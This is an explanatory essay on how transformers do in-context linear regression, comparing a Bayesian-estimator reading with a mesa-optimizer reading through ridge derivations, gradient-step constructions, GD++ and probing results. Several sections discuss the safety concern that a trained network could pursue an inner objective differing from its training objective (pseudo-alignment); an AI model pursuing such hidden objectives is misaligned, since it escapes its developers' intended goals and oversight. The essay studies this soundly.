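# Bayesian prediction or optimization: how to describe a network that does regression in context

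## Regression from examples in a prompt, and two ways to describe it

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to do a new task from examples in its input, the prompt, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a few French words with their English translations can often translate another French word. In-context regression is a simpler version of this ability. The examples are pairs of an input x and an output y related by a hidden rule, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Researchers like this setting because they can use statistics to work out the best possible prediction and measure how close a network comes to it.

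Transformers can come very close, but researchers disagree about how to describe what they do. Some describe the transformer as a learned statistical estimator, a function that turns examples into a Bayesian prediction. Others describe it as an optimizer, a procedure that minimizes the error on the examples in the prompt. The choice matters in AI safety, where researchers worry that training might produce networks that pursue objectives of their own. A small network that minimizes a loss on its prompt would give them a harmless case to study.

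### The experiment

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, established the setup that later work follows. For each training prompt, they drew a weight vector w of 20 numbers from a standard normal distribution. This vector defines the task. They drew the inputs x₁, x₂, … from the same distribution, computed each output as yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and gave the network the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …. Without being given w, the network predicted the output at each input from the pairs that came before, and training lowered the squared error of those predictions. The transformer had 12 layers and 9.5 million weights, and it trained for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, or 32 million tasks in total.

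The transformer was compared with least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on the examples. These prompts contain no noise, so 20 examples determine the 20 weights in w, and the error of least squares drops to zero. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. Fewer than 20 examples can't determine all of w, so the best method is to use the part of w that they reveal and treat the rest as zero. The transformer's predictions were close to that method's too.

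Memory of the training tasks cannot explain this. Garg and colleagues calculated that even the best-fitting of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of around 0.2. So the network computes something new from each prompt.

Later treatments usually add noise, y = w·x + ε, where ε is a random number with mean zero. Twenty noisy examples still allow a perfect fit, but that fit reproduces the noise along with the rule. How far to trust the examples now depends on which tasks were likely beforehand, and Bayesian statistics takes this into account.

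### The best possible prediction

The prior p(w) is the probability distribution over tasks before anyone has seen the prompt. In these experiments it is simply the distribution from which the experimenter draws w. Write D for the n example pairs. Bayes' rule combines prior and examples into the posterior, the distribution over tasks once the examples are in:

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) · p(y₁ | x₁, w) · … · p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

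A weight vector gets a high posterior probability if it was likely beforehand and also makes the observed outputs likely. The posterior mean is the average of the weights under this distribution:

ŵ(D) = ∫ w p(w | D) dw

The Bayes-optimal estimator is the rule M with the lowest expected loss when tasks come from the stated prior. For squared error, it minimizes E[(y − M(D, x))²], which gives M(D, x) = ŵ(D)·x. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives the remaining error, which is the spread of the posterior. No method can have a lower error on average.

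A simple example shows why the average is the best prediction under squared error. Suppose w is either +1 or −1, and after one noisy example the posterior probability of +1 is 80%. For the new input x = 1, the posterior mean predicts 0.6, even though no task in the prior has that weight. Ignoring the noise in y, the expected squared error of this prediction is 0.64, compared with 0.80 for predicting 1, as the likelier task would.

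### Why training leads toward the posterior mean

The network is trained on prompts with a squared error and is never given an explicit prior or posterior. A three-line argument shows why a sufficiently flexible network still moves toward the posterior mean. Let M(D, x) now stand for the network's prediction.

1. E[(y − M(D, x))²] = E[ E[(y − M(D, x))² | D, x] ]. The average loss over all prompts is an average of separate losses, one for each possible prompt, so a flexible enough network can lower each of them separately.
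2. E[(y − M(D, x))² | D, x] = Var(y | D, x) + (M(D, x) − E[y | D, x])². The variance is out of the network's reach. The other term vanishes only if the network outputs the conditional mean of y.
3. E[y | D, x] = ŵ(D)·x. The noise averages out, and what is left is the prediction of the posterior mean.

In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, Wakayama and Suzuki (2025) build a theory on this decomposition. They call the squared distance between the network's prediction and the best prediction the Bayes gap. For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they show that the part of the gap due to limited training data shrinks as the training prompts increase in number and length. Their result applies to the network with the lowest training loss, which gradient descent may not find.

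The argument also doesn't determine which program the network runs, since many different programs compute the same function. It specifies that function only on prompts that training can produce. On other prompts, the network can do anything without raising its training loss. Wakayama and Suzuki bound how much worse the predictions can get when the input distribution shifts, but the bound loosens in proportion to the distance between the old and new distributions.

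Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, had already used the same idea to get more than a mean. They trained transformers to output a whole distribution for y and scored them by the probability they gave to the true value. The best possible output is then the posterior predictive distribution,

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw,

the distribution of the next output averaged over the posterior. In one test, where no exact formula exists, their network came closer to this distribution than two standard methods and ran more than 200 times faster. At no point did their procedure compute the posterior over tasks. A network can therefore make Bayesian predictions without a training signal that refers to the posterior, and perhaps without any internal counterpart of it.

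### Inside the network: linear attention and the running state

A transformer keeps one vector, or state, for each position in the prompt. In the layout that Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, use, position i starts with the pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the last position starts with (x, 0), where the zero holds the place of the missing answer. An attention layer lets the positions exchange information. Each position compares its own state with the others, turns the comparisons into weights, and collects a weighted sum of what the others hold. In a standard transformer a function called softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Linear self-attention omits the softmax. Writing hᵢ for the state at position i, and Q, K and V for matrices that training sets, the layer computes

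new hᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ (Qhᵢ · Khⱼ) Vhⱼ

The layer adds only sums of products of its inputs, so we can analyze it by hand. Let Q and K pick out the x part of each state and V the y part. The last position then receives Σⱼ (x·xⱼ) yⱼ, in which each example's output is weighted by the dot product of its input with the new input x. Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, up to a constant factor, this is also the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights. This formula predicts poorly. Garg and colleagues had used it as one of their simple baselines, and their trained transformer did far better.

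The formula starts with a bare hᵢ because each layer adds an update to the state instead of replacing it. The state therefore runs through the whole network, and each layer reads what earlier layers have left there. Zhao compares depth to computation time for this reason. An iterative solver has the same structure, since it repeatedly adds a correction to its current guess. But this similarity does little to prove that the network is a solver, because image classifiers commonly have additive connections too, and few people would call them solvers. One has to find out what the state contains, in particular whether it holds a guess at w or y that later layers improve.

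### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for elements that score high on an objective, where the system itself explicitly represents that objective.

Applied to regression, the definition has four requirements. The first is a search space, which could be the set of all weight vectors w or the set of all numbers the network might output. The second is a search, a process that compares candidates or moves from one to a better one. The third is a score. The obvious choice is the squared error on the prompt, L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)², where lower is better, perhaps with a penalty on large weights. The fourth is that the network represents this score explicitly, since behaving as if it were minimizing the score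 is not enough to meet the definition.

That last point matters a lot to Hubinger and colleagues. They write that whether a system is an optimizer is a "property of its internal structure", which input-output behavior does not settle. A bottle cap, in their example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search; its designer did the searching. By the same standard, a network whose outputs minimize squared error need not be minimizing anything itself, because training may have done all the minimizing beforehand.

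The definition is still imprecise. The 2019 text does not settle whether evaluating a fixed formula counts as a search if the formula gives the minimum of L, or whether L is explicitly represented in a network that only ever computes its slope. In the version they published as a series of posts, Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which makes it hard to tell whether a given model is one. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger again said that optimization is notoriously hard to define, and he called their definition "very mechanistic".

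Training is an optimizer, because gradient descent searches for network weights that give a low loss. That loss is the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it optimizes for is its inner objective (called the "mesa-objective" in the 2019 paper). The mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it.

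The safety worry arises because the inner objective is not guaranteed to equal the base objective. For in-context regression, the base objective is the squared error on an output that the network has not seen, averaged over millions of prompts. The candidate for an inner objective is the squared error on the pairs already in the prompt. With noisy data, a network that drove the error on those pairs to zero would often predict the unseen output badly.

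### Two readings of the same network

On the Bayesian reading, the network's whole purpose is to compute a posterior prediction. Training fixes the function once, and the network then applies it to each new prompt. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes networks of the kind that Müller and colleagues trained as processing new data in a single forward pass, with no iterative adaptation. This moves computation from test time to pretraining, which statisticians call amortized inference. The training argument supports this reading, which does not depend on the architecture.

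The optimizer reading describes the network as minimizing a loss on the prompt. A good minimizer reaches the posterior mean when the loss suits the prior. This reading is attractive because it explains what successive layers do, and in some cases the explanation is exact. For example, in *Context Collapse* (2026), a multi-layer linear transformer whose weights satisfy a sparsity constraint carries out successive steps of a form of gradient descent.

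The 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues gives some support to both descriptions. They expected mesa-optimizers to arise where tasks are too diverse for training to prepare an answer for each, because search at run time can adapt to the task at hand. Regression with a new w in every prompt looks like such a case. But they also pointed out that tic-tac-toe needs no search, since a few simple rules play it perfectly. Linear regression may be more like tic-tac-toe, because a fixed formula gives the least-squares answer for every w.

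Some authors treat the two readings as rivals. Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, want to replace "implicit optimization" with "optimal inference" as the explanation of in-context learning. They construct prediction tasks in which the noise at one moment resembles the noise just before, and prove that a Bayesian predictor beats every method that minimizes squared error as if the noise were independent. This result compares a correct model of the noise with an incorrect one, so I doubt that it separates inference from optimization. For a linear system of this kind, with Gaussian noise and known parameters, the Bayesian prediction also minimizes a quadratic loss that takes the correlations into account.

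*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) proposes to reconcile the two readings by treating the gradient-descent results as "algorithmic realizations of the Bayesian predictor". On this view, the Bayesian description names the function and gradient descent is a way to compute it. This is sensible, and it may be enough for a statistician, but it does not settle whether a given network is an optimizer in the 2019 sense, because that depends on which of the many possible programs the network runs.

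A fact about a trained network's predictions could make one reading right and the other wrong, most likely on prompts unlike those in training, since both readings can lead to the same number on ordinary prompts. So could a fact about its running state, such as a guess that improves from layer to layer, or about what happens when someone alters the part of the network that is supposed to hold the loss. If no fact distinguishes the readings, both are right, and calling the network an optimizer adds nothing to calling it a good estimator.

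## Ridge regression under a Gaussian prior

When the task weights and the noise both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, the Bayesian and optimizer readings describe exactly the same function. The posterior mean of the weights is then the solution of a ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error on the examples plus a penalty on large weights. Since the two readings give the same predictions here, this is a good case for asking what else the choice between them could depend on.

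### From the prior to the penalty

Suppose that each weight in w is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², written w ~ N(0, τ²I), and that the noise in each output is normal with mean 0 and variance σ².

1. The formula for the normal distribution gives p(w) ∝ exp(−|w|²/2τ²) for the prior and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ∝ exp(−(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²/2σ²) for each example.
2. Bayes' rule multiplies these factors, which adds their exponents. The posterior is p(w | D) ∝ exp(−J(w)/2σ²), where J(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²)·|w|².
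3. The posterior is highest where J is lowest. The most probable weight vector is therefore the ridge estimate with penalty λ = σ²/τ².
4. J is quadratic in w, so the posterior is itself normal. A normal distribution has its mean at its peak, so the posterior mean also minimizes J.

Setting the slope of J to zero gives the closed-form solution

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of the matrix X are the inputs, y lists the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. More noise raises λ and pulls the estimate toward zero, while a wider prior lowers λ and lets the examples count for more. As Zhao notes, a network trained on many such tasks can learn how far to trust the examples as well as how to fit them.

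Step 3 has a counterpart for other priors and other noise, because the most probable weights always minimize a misfit plus a penalty. Gaussian noise makes the misfit a squared error, and a Gaussian prior makes the penalty a squared length. Step 4 relies on both assumptions, since without them the posterior can be lopsided and its mean can differ from its peak, as it does for some priors covered in a later section. Even then, if the means and variances are as above, ridge regression has the lowest expected squared error of any estimator that is linear in the outputs, though a nonlinear one may do better.

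The derivation does not assume a transformer. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) uses the same ridge estimator as a benchmark for multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention layers. The penalty λ is nσ², where n is the number of weights, which corresponds to a prior variance of 1/n for each weight. With 8 weights and σ² = 0.05, λ is 0.4.

### The calculation on two examples

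Take a single weight, set σ² = τ² = 1, and let the prompt contain the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3). Then λ = 1 and

J(w) = (2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² + w² = 6w² − 16w + 13 = 6(w − 4/3)² + 7/3

J(w) is smallest at w = 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The posterior is proportional to exp(−J(w)/2), and therefore to exp(−3(w − 4/3)²), so it is a normal distribution with mean 4/3 and variance 1/6. Least squares leaves out the final w² term and gives w = 8/5 = 1.60. For the new input x = 3, the posterior mean predicts 4.0 and least squares predicts 4.8.

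The posterior mean fits the two examples worse than least squares does, with a squared error of 0.56 compared with 0.20. A network that answers 1.33 is therefore not minimizing the plain squared error on its prompt. If it minimizes anything there, it minimizes J, and the value λ = 1 in J cannot be inferred from the two pairs. The network can only have learned this value in training, so an inner objective of this kind would combine the examples in the prompt with a fact about the training distribution.

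### Bayesian inference written as optimization

J is not the only objective that leads to 1.33. Recall that the posterior mean also minimizes the expected squared error, which for a guess a is

R(a) = E[(w − a)² | D] = (a − 4/3)² + 1/6

Unlike the link to ridge regression, this holds for any posterior with a finite variance, Gaussian or not. In the example, J(a) = 6R(a) + 4/3, so the two objectives rank all guesses in the same order. With several weights, the same guess minimizes both objectives, but they can rank the other guesses differently. J penalizes errors more heavily in directions that the examples constrain well, while R weights all directions equally. A search that stopped before reaching the minimum could therefore leave different errors depending on which objective it used.

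Bayes' rule itself also solves a minimization problem, in which the candidates are whole probability distributions q over w:

F(q) = E_q[−log p(y | X, w)] + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the expected misfit to the examples when w is drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior p, defined as E_q[log(q(w)/p(w))]. It is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise. Fitting the examples badly and moving away from the prior both increase F, and the posterior is the distribution that minimizes F.

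Zellner's *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988) reached this result by treating inference as information processing. A rule takes in a prior and a likelihood and outputs a new distribution, and Zellner looked for the rule that keeps the information in the output as close as possible to the information in the input. His criterion is F plus the constant log p(y | X). Bayes' rule minimizes it, and the minimum is zero. He interpreted this to mean that the rule neither loses nor adds information.

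Likelihood times prior equals posterior times p(y | X), so F(q) is the divergence of q from the posterior, minus log p(y | X). The last term doesn't depend on q, so F(q) is smallest when q is the posterior. Solomon Kullback, one of the two statisticians the divergence is named after, pointed out this short proof in a comment printed with the article and called Zellner's longer derivation unnecessary. The proof makes the result somewhat less surprising, because it shows that the criterion amounts to a distance from the posterior. José Bernardo, also commenting, doubted Zellner's measure of the information in the likelihood and argued that the result could be no stronger than the choice of criterion. Zellner replied that weighting the prior and the likelihood differently would lead to a rule other than Bayes'. In the running example, counting the misfit twice moves the mean from 1.33 to 16/11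 ≈ 1.45.

Later work has made the choice of divergence look less arbitrary. According to *Coherent Information Deletion* (Montcho, Rue and Filippone, 2026), Bissiri and co-authors showed in 2016 that, within a broad class of divergences, only multiples of the Kullback–Leibler divergence always give the same result whether two batches of data are processed one after the other or together. This requirement does not fix the multiple, so the relative weight of data and prior remains open. Montcho and colleagues also prove a counterpart for removing data. Removing the example (2, 3) from the posterior above gives a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/2, which also minimizes a criterion like Zellner's.

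We can carry out Zellner's minimization by hand on the two examples. Let q be a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Up to a constant,

F = ½(6m² − 16m + 13) + ½(6v − log v)

The first bracket is J(m), so Zellner's problem contains the ridge problem. Minimizing it gives m = 1.33, and minimizing the second bracket gives v = 1/6. Without the divergence term, the minimum moves to m = 1.60 and v = 0, which puts all the probability on the least-squares answer. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019) make the general point in *Generalized Variational Inference* that the divergence keeps the solution a distribution instead of a single best fit. They also trace the result to two 1975 papers, one by Csiszár and one by Donsker and Varadhan.

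Khan and Rue (2021) work in the other direction in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, deriving well-known optimization algorithms from Zellner's objective. If the candidates are normal distributions with a fixed variance, one further approximation yields gradient descent. If the variance can change as well, the result is Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss along with its slope. The closed-form solution of ridge regression follows from the same objective. Khan and Rue do not claim that the Bayesian derivation explains why these algorithms work well.

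This makes it easy to say that a network solves an optimization problem. Knoblauch and colleagues write that any posterior is the result of a suitably specified one. If that were enough to make a system an optimizer, a student applying Bayes' rule on paper would be minimizing a functional over all probability distributions, regardless of the steps they wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this conclusion by distinguishing a system's inner objective from its behavioral objective, which an observer could infer from its behavior. They concede that arguably even a brick has a behavioral objective, which is to behave as bricks do. J is much more informative because it predicts the network's answers to new prompts, but it is still only a behavioral objective until someone shows that the network uses it.

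### Why accurate predictions cannot settle it

For any prompt, however unlikely under the prior, the posterior mean and the minimizer of J are the same vector, so they give the same prediction for every new input. Someone who sees only prompts and predictions therefore cannot tell a program that applies Bayes' rule from one that searches for the minimum. More accurate measurements can make us more confident that the network computes this function, but both readings already assume that it does.

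In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on linear regression and computed the average squared difference between the networks' predictions and those of textbook methods. On noiseless problems with 8 weights, a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares. On noisy problems, large enough transformers approached the Bayesian estimator. Akyürek and colleagues note that this measure captures agreement between outputs, whatever algorithm produced them. Their second measure compares weight vectors, but they infer those vectors from predictions, so it can't identify the algorithm either.

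They also proved that a transformer can do ridge regression in at least two ways. In one, groups of layers take steps of gradient descent on the penalized loss. In the other, they build up the inverse matrix in the closed-form solution one example at a time, using the Sherman–Morrison formula. On the running data, the inverse starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first example and reaches 1/6 after the second. The corresponding estimates are 0, 1 and 1.33. Gradient descent approaches the same 1.33 through different intermediate values, shown in the next section.

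The training loss also doesn't depend on the method the network uses. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) shows that, for a single layer of linear self-attention and a prior variance of 1, the loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector the layer effectively applies to the new input and the ridge estimate. One such layer can't match the ridge estimate exactly, because that requires a matrix inverse and the layer only computes sums of simple products.

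Real networks usually only approximate the ridge estimate, and their errors may help show how they compute it. For example, gradient descent converges most slowly in the directions that the examples constrain least, so a network that runs a few steps of it should have its largest errors in those directions. But a test like this works only because the network does not exactly compute the function that the Bayesian and optimization readings share.

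### Is the distinction empty?

The two readings could differ even if they imply the same predictions on ordinary prompts. A child who has memorized the multiplication table up to 12 and one who has learned long multiplication give the same answers up to 12 × 12, but they use different methods, and only the second can go on to 13 × 17. Likewise, an optimizer and a learned estimator could differ in how they compute their predictions or in what they predict on unusual prompts.

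The optimizer and Bayesian readings can explain equally well why a network does worse on prompts with an unfamiliar amount of noise. Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on regression tasks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and another on tasks with 0.5. Under the same prior, the right penalty is 25 times larger for the noisier tasks. Each network was nearly optimal at its own noise level and worse at the other. The optimizer reading can attribute this to a fixed λ in the inner objective. That would be a mild case of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, in which the inner objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. The Bayesian reading can attribute it to a fixed assumption about the noise. On the running data, if the noise variance dropped to 0.1, the best estimate would be 8/5.1 = 1.57, but under either reading a network that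 kept λ = 1 would still answer 1.33.

Bai and colleagues also trained a transformer on both noise levels together. After 20 examples, its error was close to the best possible on both kinds of task, and lower than that of ridge regression with any single penalty. With two noise levels, the candidate programs can make different predictions on a short prompt. An exact Bayesian would average the ridge estimates for the two levels, weighted by each level's probability given the prompt. The program that Bai and colleagues construct by hand holds back some examples and picks the penalty that predicts them best. Comparing the two tests only these particular programs.

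A change of scale can test whether the network has learned a general procedure. Multiplying both outputs in the running example by ten gives the examples (1, 20) and (2, 30) and a ridge estimate of 13.3, a weight that the prior almost never produces. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its own objective under such a shift, because it computes its behavior from that objective. A network that had only learned to approximate the ridge estimate in the usual range might give a quite different answer. An answer of 13.3 would therefore be evidence for a general procedure, but not for a search, since the closed-form solution and exact Bayesian inference with the original prior also give 13.3.

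Under the 2019 definition, the readings do differ about the network's inner workings, because only the optimizer reading requires a search guided by a represented objective. The two readings could also describe one network at different levels, a possibility left for the later comparison of all the cases. Akyürek and colleagues found that late layers of their networks encode the weight vector, along with sums of products of the example data. They call this evidence preliminary. It favors neither reading, because the closed-form solution and gradient descent both use quantities of this kind.

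Even finding the posterior variance inside the network would not settle whether it is doing Bayesian prediction or optimization. In the running example the variance is 1/6, which a Bayesian would call the remaining uncertainty about w. But Newton's method, applied to J/2, also multiplies the slope by 1/6 to get its step. Starting from w = 0, where the slope is −8, it moves by 8 × 1/6 and reaches 1.33 in one step. The closed-form solution is the same multiplication, and it is hard to call this a search when no second candidate comes up. Better evidence of a search would be a guess that already uses all the examples, is wrong at first, and gets closer to 1.33 in later layers.

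## Linear attention trained to take gradient steps

Gradient descent produces guesses of this kind. It starts at some w, computes the slope of the loss there, moves a short distance downhill, and repeats. In the running example, half the penalized loss, J/2, has slope 6w − 8. From w = 0, steps of size 0.1 lead to 0.80, then 1.12, then 1.25, and further steps approach 1.33. A step of size 1/6, the Newton step from the previous section, reaches 1.33 at once.

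In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and co-authors showed how layers of linear self-attention can carry out gradient steps, and found that some trained networks behave as if their layers do this. Some AI safety researchers took this as strong evidence that training can produce mesa-optimizers. Others replied that the network has no objective in any interesting sense. They disagree partly about the experiments and partly about what "objective" means.

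### One step per layer

As the first section noted, one layer of linear self-attention can compute the prediction after one gradient step from w = 0. For half the plain squared error, L/2, a step of size η leads to w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

On the running example with η = 0.1, the formula gives w = 0.1 × (1·2 + 2·3) = 0.80, so the prediction at x = 3 is 2.4.

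The penalty in J has zero gradient at w = 0, so the first gradient step is the same for J as for L. It is also the same for −Σᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ), which has the same gradient at zero but no minimum. So if a one-layer network computes this formula, we learn very little about which loss it is minimizing, if any.

The second step is harder, because it needs the slope at 0.80 instead of at zero. In the gradient-descent construction by Akyürek and colleagues, the network writes w into its state and updates it there. Von Oswald and co-authors leave w out and change the data instead. Each of their layers replaces every target in the prompt:

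yᵢ ← yᵢ − η Σⱼ yⱼ (xⱼ·xᵢ)

The sum is the current step's prediction at xᵢ, so the new target is the remaining error at that point. Because the model is linear in its weights, y − (w + v)·x = (y − w·x) − v·x, so fitting these errors from zero has the same effect as continuing to fit the original targets from 0.80.

In the running example, the targets 2 and 3 become 1.2 and 1.4 after one layer, and 0.8 and 0.6 after two. The last position holds the new input x = 3 and a zero in place of the answer. The same update changes this zero to −2.4 after one layer, −3.6 after two and −4.2 after three, and flipping the sign of the final value gives the prediction, 4.2. The sums must include only the example positions, because otherwise the network's own guess would be used as data.

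These predictions approach 4.8, the least-squares answer, because the update leaves out the penalty. Adding the artificial example (1, 0) to the prompt can supply it, since that example's squared error is w², which equals the penalty when λ = 1. Stopping early can have a similar effect. Two steps of size 0.118 on the plain loss end at 1.33, the ridge estimate, although the same two steps would miss the ridge estimate on other prompts. A network that stops early on L could therefore look like one that finishes minimizing J.

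The construction passes one test for a search, since its state contains a guess that uses all the examples and improves from layer to layer. But the guess is a prediction, and the state never contains w. The state also contains the error on each example. One could compute L from these errors, but no layer squares and sums them.

### What trained layers do

Von Oswald and co-authors trained small networks on toy regression problems and compared them with gradient descent. For a single linear layer, the losses and predictions matched. They also compared sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when the input changes slightly. For a linear predictor w·x, the sensitivities to x are the entries of w, so this comparison shows whether both methods arrived at the same weights. The cosine similarity between the two sets of sensitivities reached 1, which means they point in the same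 direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, but a difference in length would have shown up in the losses.

All three comparisons concern only inputs and outputs, so they don't show how the layer computes its predictions. Von Oswald and co-authors also applied the trained layer repeatedly, and the loss fell along the same curve as under gradient descent. This looks like better evidence that the layer has learned a reusable step, but part of the result comes from the architecture. A layer uses the same matrices at every position, so if it writes a gradient-descent prediction into the empty slot, it also subtracts such predictions from the examples' targets.

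Mahankali and colleagues later proved that, for one linear attention layer, the match follows from minimizing the training loss. If inputs and task weights are drawn from standard normal distributions, the layer with the lowest possible training loss outputs η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) for a particular value of η.

A symmetry argument makes the result plausible. The layer effectively applies a weight vector to the new input, and this vector can only contain sums of products such as yᵢxᵢ, yᵢ² and products of two inputs. If w changes sign, so do all the outputs and the correct prediction, but the sums of yᵢ² and of input products stay the same, so they cannot help. That leaves Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, possibly multiplied by a matrix. The standard normal distribution is the same in every direction, so the best matrix also treats all directions alike, which makes it a number η times the identity.

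We can work out this number from their formula. For n examples, d weights and noise variance σ², it comes to

η = 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²)

With two examples, one weight and σ² = 1, the best fixed step size for the average prompt is 0.2. On the running data, this step gives w = 1.60, which overshoots the posterior mean of 1.33 and matches the least-squares answer only by coincidence. The inputs, 1 and 2, are larger than usual, which makes the loss steeper, so a shorter step of 1/6 is needed to reach the posterior mean. The layer cannot make this adjustment because it uses the same step size for every prompt.

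The theorem concerns the lowest point of the training loss, which training might not reach. As Mahankali and colleagues report, Zhang and co-authors (2023) proved that gradient flow, an idealized training process with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum for one linear layer.

### How much of the match comes from linearity

A skeptic can say that the match was almost guaranteed. One step of gradient descent on a linear model is a very simple function of the targets and the new input, and a linear attention layer can express only simple functions. We may therefore learn something about the layer's limits from the match, but nothing about optimization.

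The objection goes slightly too far, because most settings of the layer's matrices do not compute a gradient step, and training has to find one that does. But the theory supports much of it. When Mahankali and colleagues replaced the linear rule behind the data with nonlinear ones, including random neural networks of any depth, the best single layer still took one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss. It fits a linear model even to nonlinear data because a single layer can do no better. The distribution of the inputs matters more than the rule. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step, meaning it first multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix.

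For a single layer, it is true that the network does gradient descent, but this adds little to saying that it computes the best function of this form. A stronger case for the gradient descent description has to come from deeper networks, where the description makes predictions about intermediate results.

### Deeper networks and GD++

Networks with several linear layers did not match plain gradient descent. They generally did better than it with the same number of steps, and the cosine similarity of the sensitivities stayed below 1. Von Oswald and co-authors then found a variant that did match, which they called GD++. In this variant, each layer rewrites the inputs as well as the targets:

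xᵢ ← (I − γXᵀX) xᵢ

where γ is a single number that they tuned. With this change the cosine similarity went back up to 1.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 1 in the other. Plain gradient descent must take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. With a step size of 0.1, one step removes all the error in the steep direction but only 10% in the shallow one. The extra step in GD++, rewriting the inputs with γ = 0.05, lowers the curvatures to 2.5 and about 0.9. A step size of 0.4 then no longer overshoots, and it removes 36% of the shallow error. GD++ therefore corrects for curvature, as Newton's method does, but only roughly and without inverting a matrix.

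One objection is that GD++ was not a standard algorithm, and a good fit is weaker evidence if researchers can modify gradient descent until it matches the trained network. It also seems odd that GD++ appears only in networks with more than one layer if it works so much better than plain gradient descent.

GD++ and plain gradient descent give the same prediction when there is only one layer. A GD++ layer rewrites the inputs and targets at the same time, so it uses the old inputs to update the targets, and the new inputs have no effect on the prediction until the next layer.

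The first point can be partly answered, because one tuned number gives little freedom and later theoretical work derived the same family of algorithms without fitting it to a trained network. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Preconditioned Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) analyzed the training loss of linear transformers. They proved that, in networks with several layers, certain critical points of this loss, where its slope is zero, carry out one preconditioned gradient step per layer. Mahankali and colleagues report that Ahn and Cheng's team also found critical points that carry out a generalized GD++ when the layers have more freedom.

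A critical point may not be a minimum, and training may not converge to it. Ahn and colleagues identified the global minimum for two layers, but only for inputs that vary equally in all directions and for matrices with most entries fixed at zero. At that minimum, the network takes two preconditioned gradient steps. The theory makes GD++ look much less arbitrary, but it does not prove that an ordinary multi-layer network learns it.

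### Softmax attention

The evidence is weaker for softmax attention, which practical transformers use. A single softmax layer that von Oswald and co-authors trained did not match gradient descent. In one of their softmax experiments, the cosine similarity came close to 1 but did not reach it. Networks that combined linear attention with nonlinear layers also fell short of an exact match. A near match could mean that the network approximates gradient descent, or that it uses a different method that gives similar answers.

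Akyürek and colleagues tested standard transformers of different depths on noiseless problems with fewer examples than weights. Of the textbook methods they tried, a single gradient step came closest to the one-layer networks, though they say the fit was poor in absolute terms. Ridge regression came closest to networks with two to four layers, and least squares to those with eight or more.

This could be a switch between three algorithms or a single algorithm with a growing number of steps, and the experiment does not distinguish the two. On noiseless data, stopping gradient descent early leaves the weights too small in directions where the loss is shallow, as a ridge penalty does. Adding steps reduces this shrinkage, so the answers would move from something like a ridge estimate toward least squares.

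Their experiments with noise point to the prior instead. They varied the noise and the spread of the task weights, and in every combination the ridge penalty that best matched the network's predictions was the Bayes-optimal one, σ²/τ². If these networks take gradient steps, training must have set the effective penalty through an explicit term, the step size or the number of steps.

Akyürek and colleagues found evidence that networks encode the weight vector and sums of products by using probes, small auxiliary networks trained to recover quantities from the hidden states. On problems with four weights, the probes could recover the sums Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Probes recovered the sums much less accurately in a control network that had nothing to learn from the prompt because all its training tasks had the same w. That the sums could be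 recovered at an earlier layer than the weights does not favor gradient descent over the closed-form solution, since both begin with these sums.

Finding w in the network is some evidence against the version of gradient descent that only rewrites targets. But nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, so the network does not store w in a simple form, and a nonlinear probe may do some of the computation itself. The probes also tested for the final estimate. Detecting gradient descent would require probing for the intermediate estimates, such as 0.80 and 1.12, and finding them in the right order.

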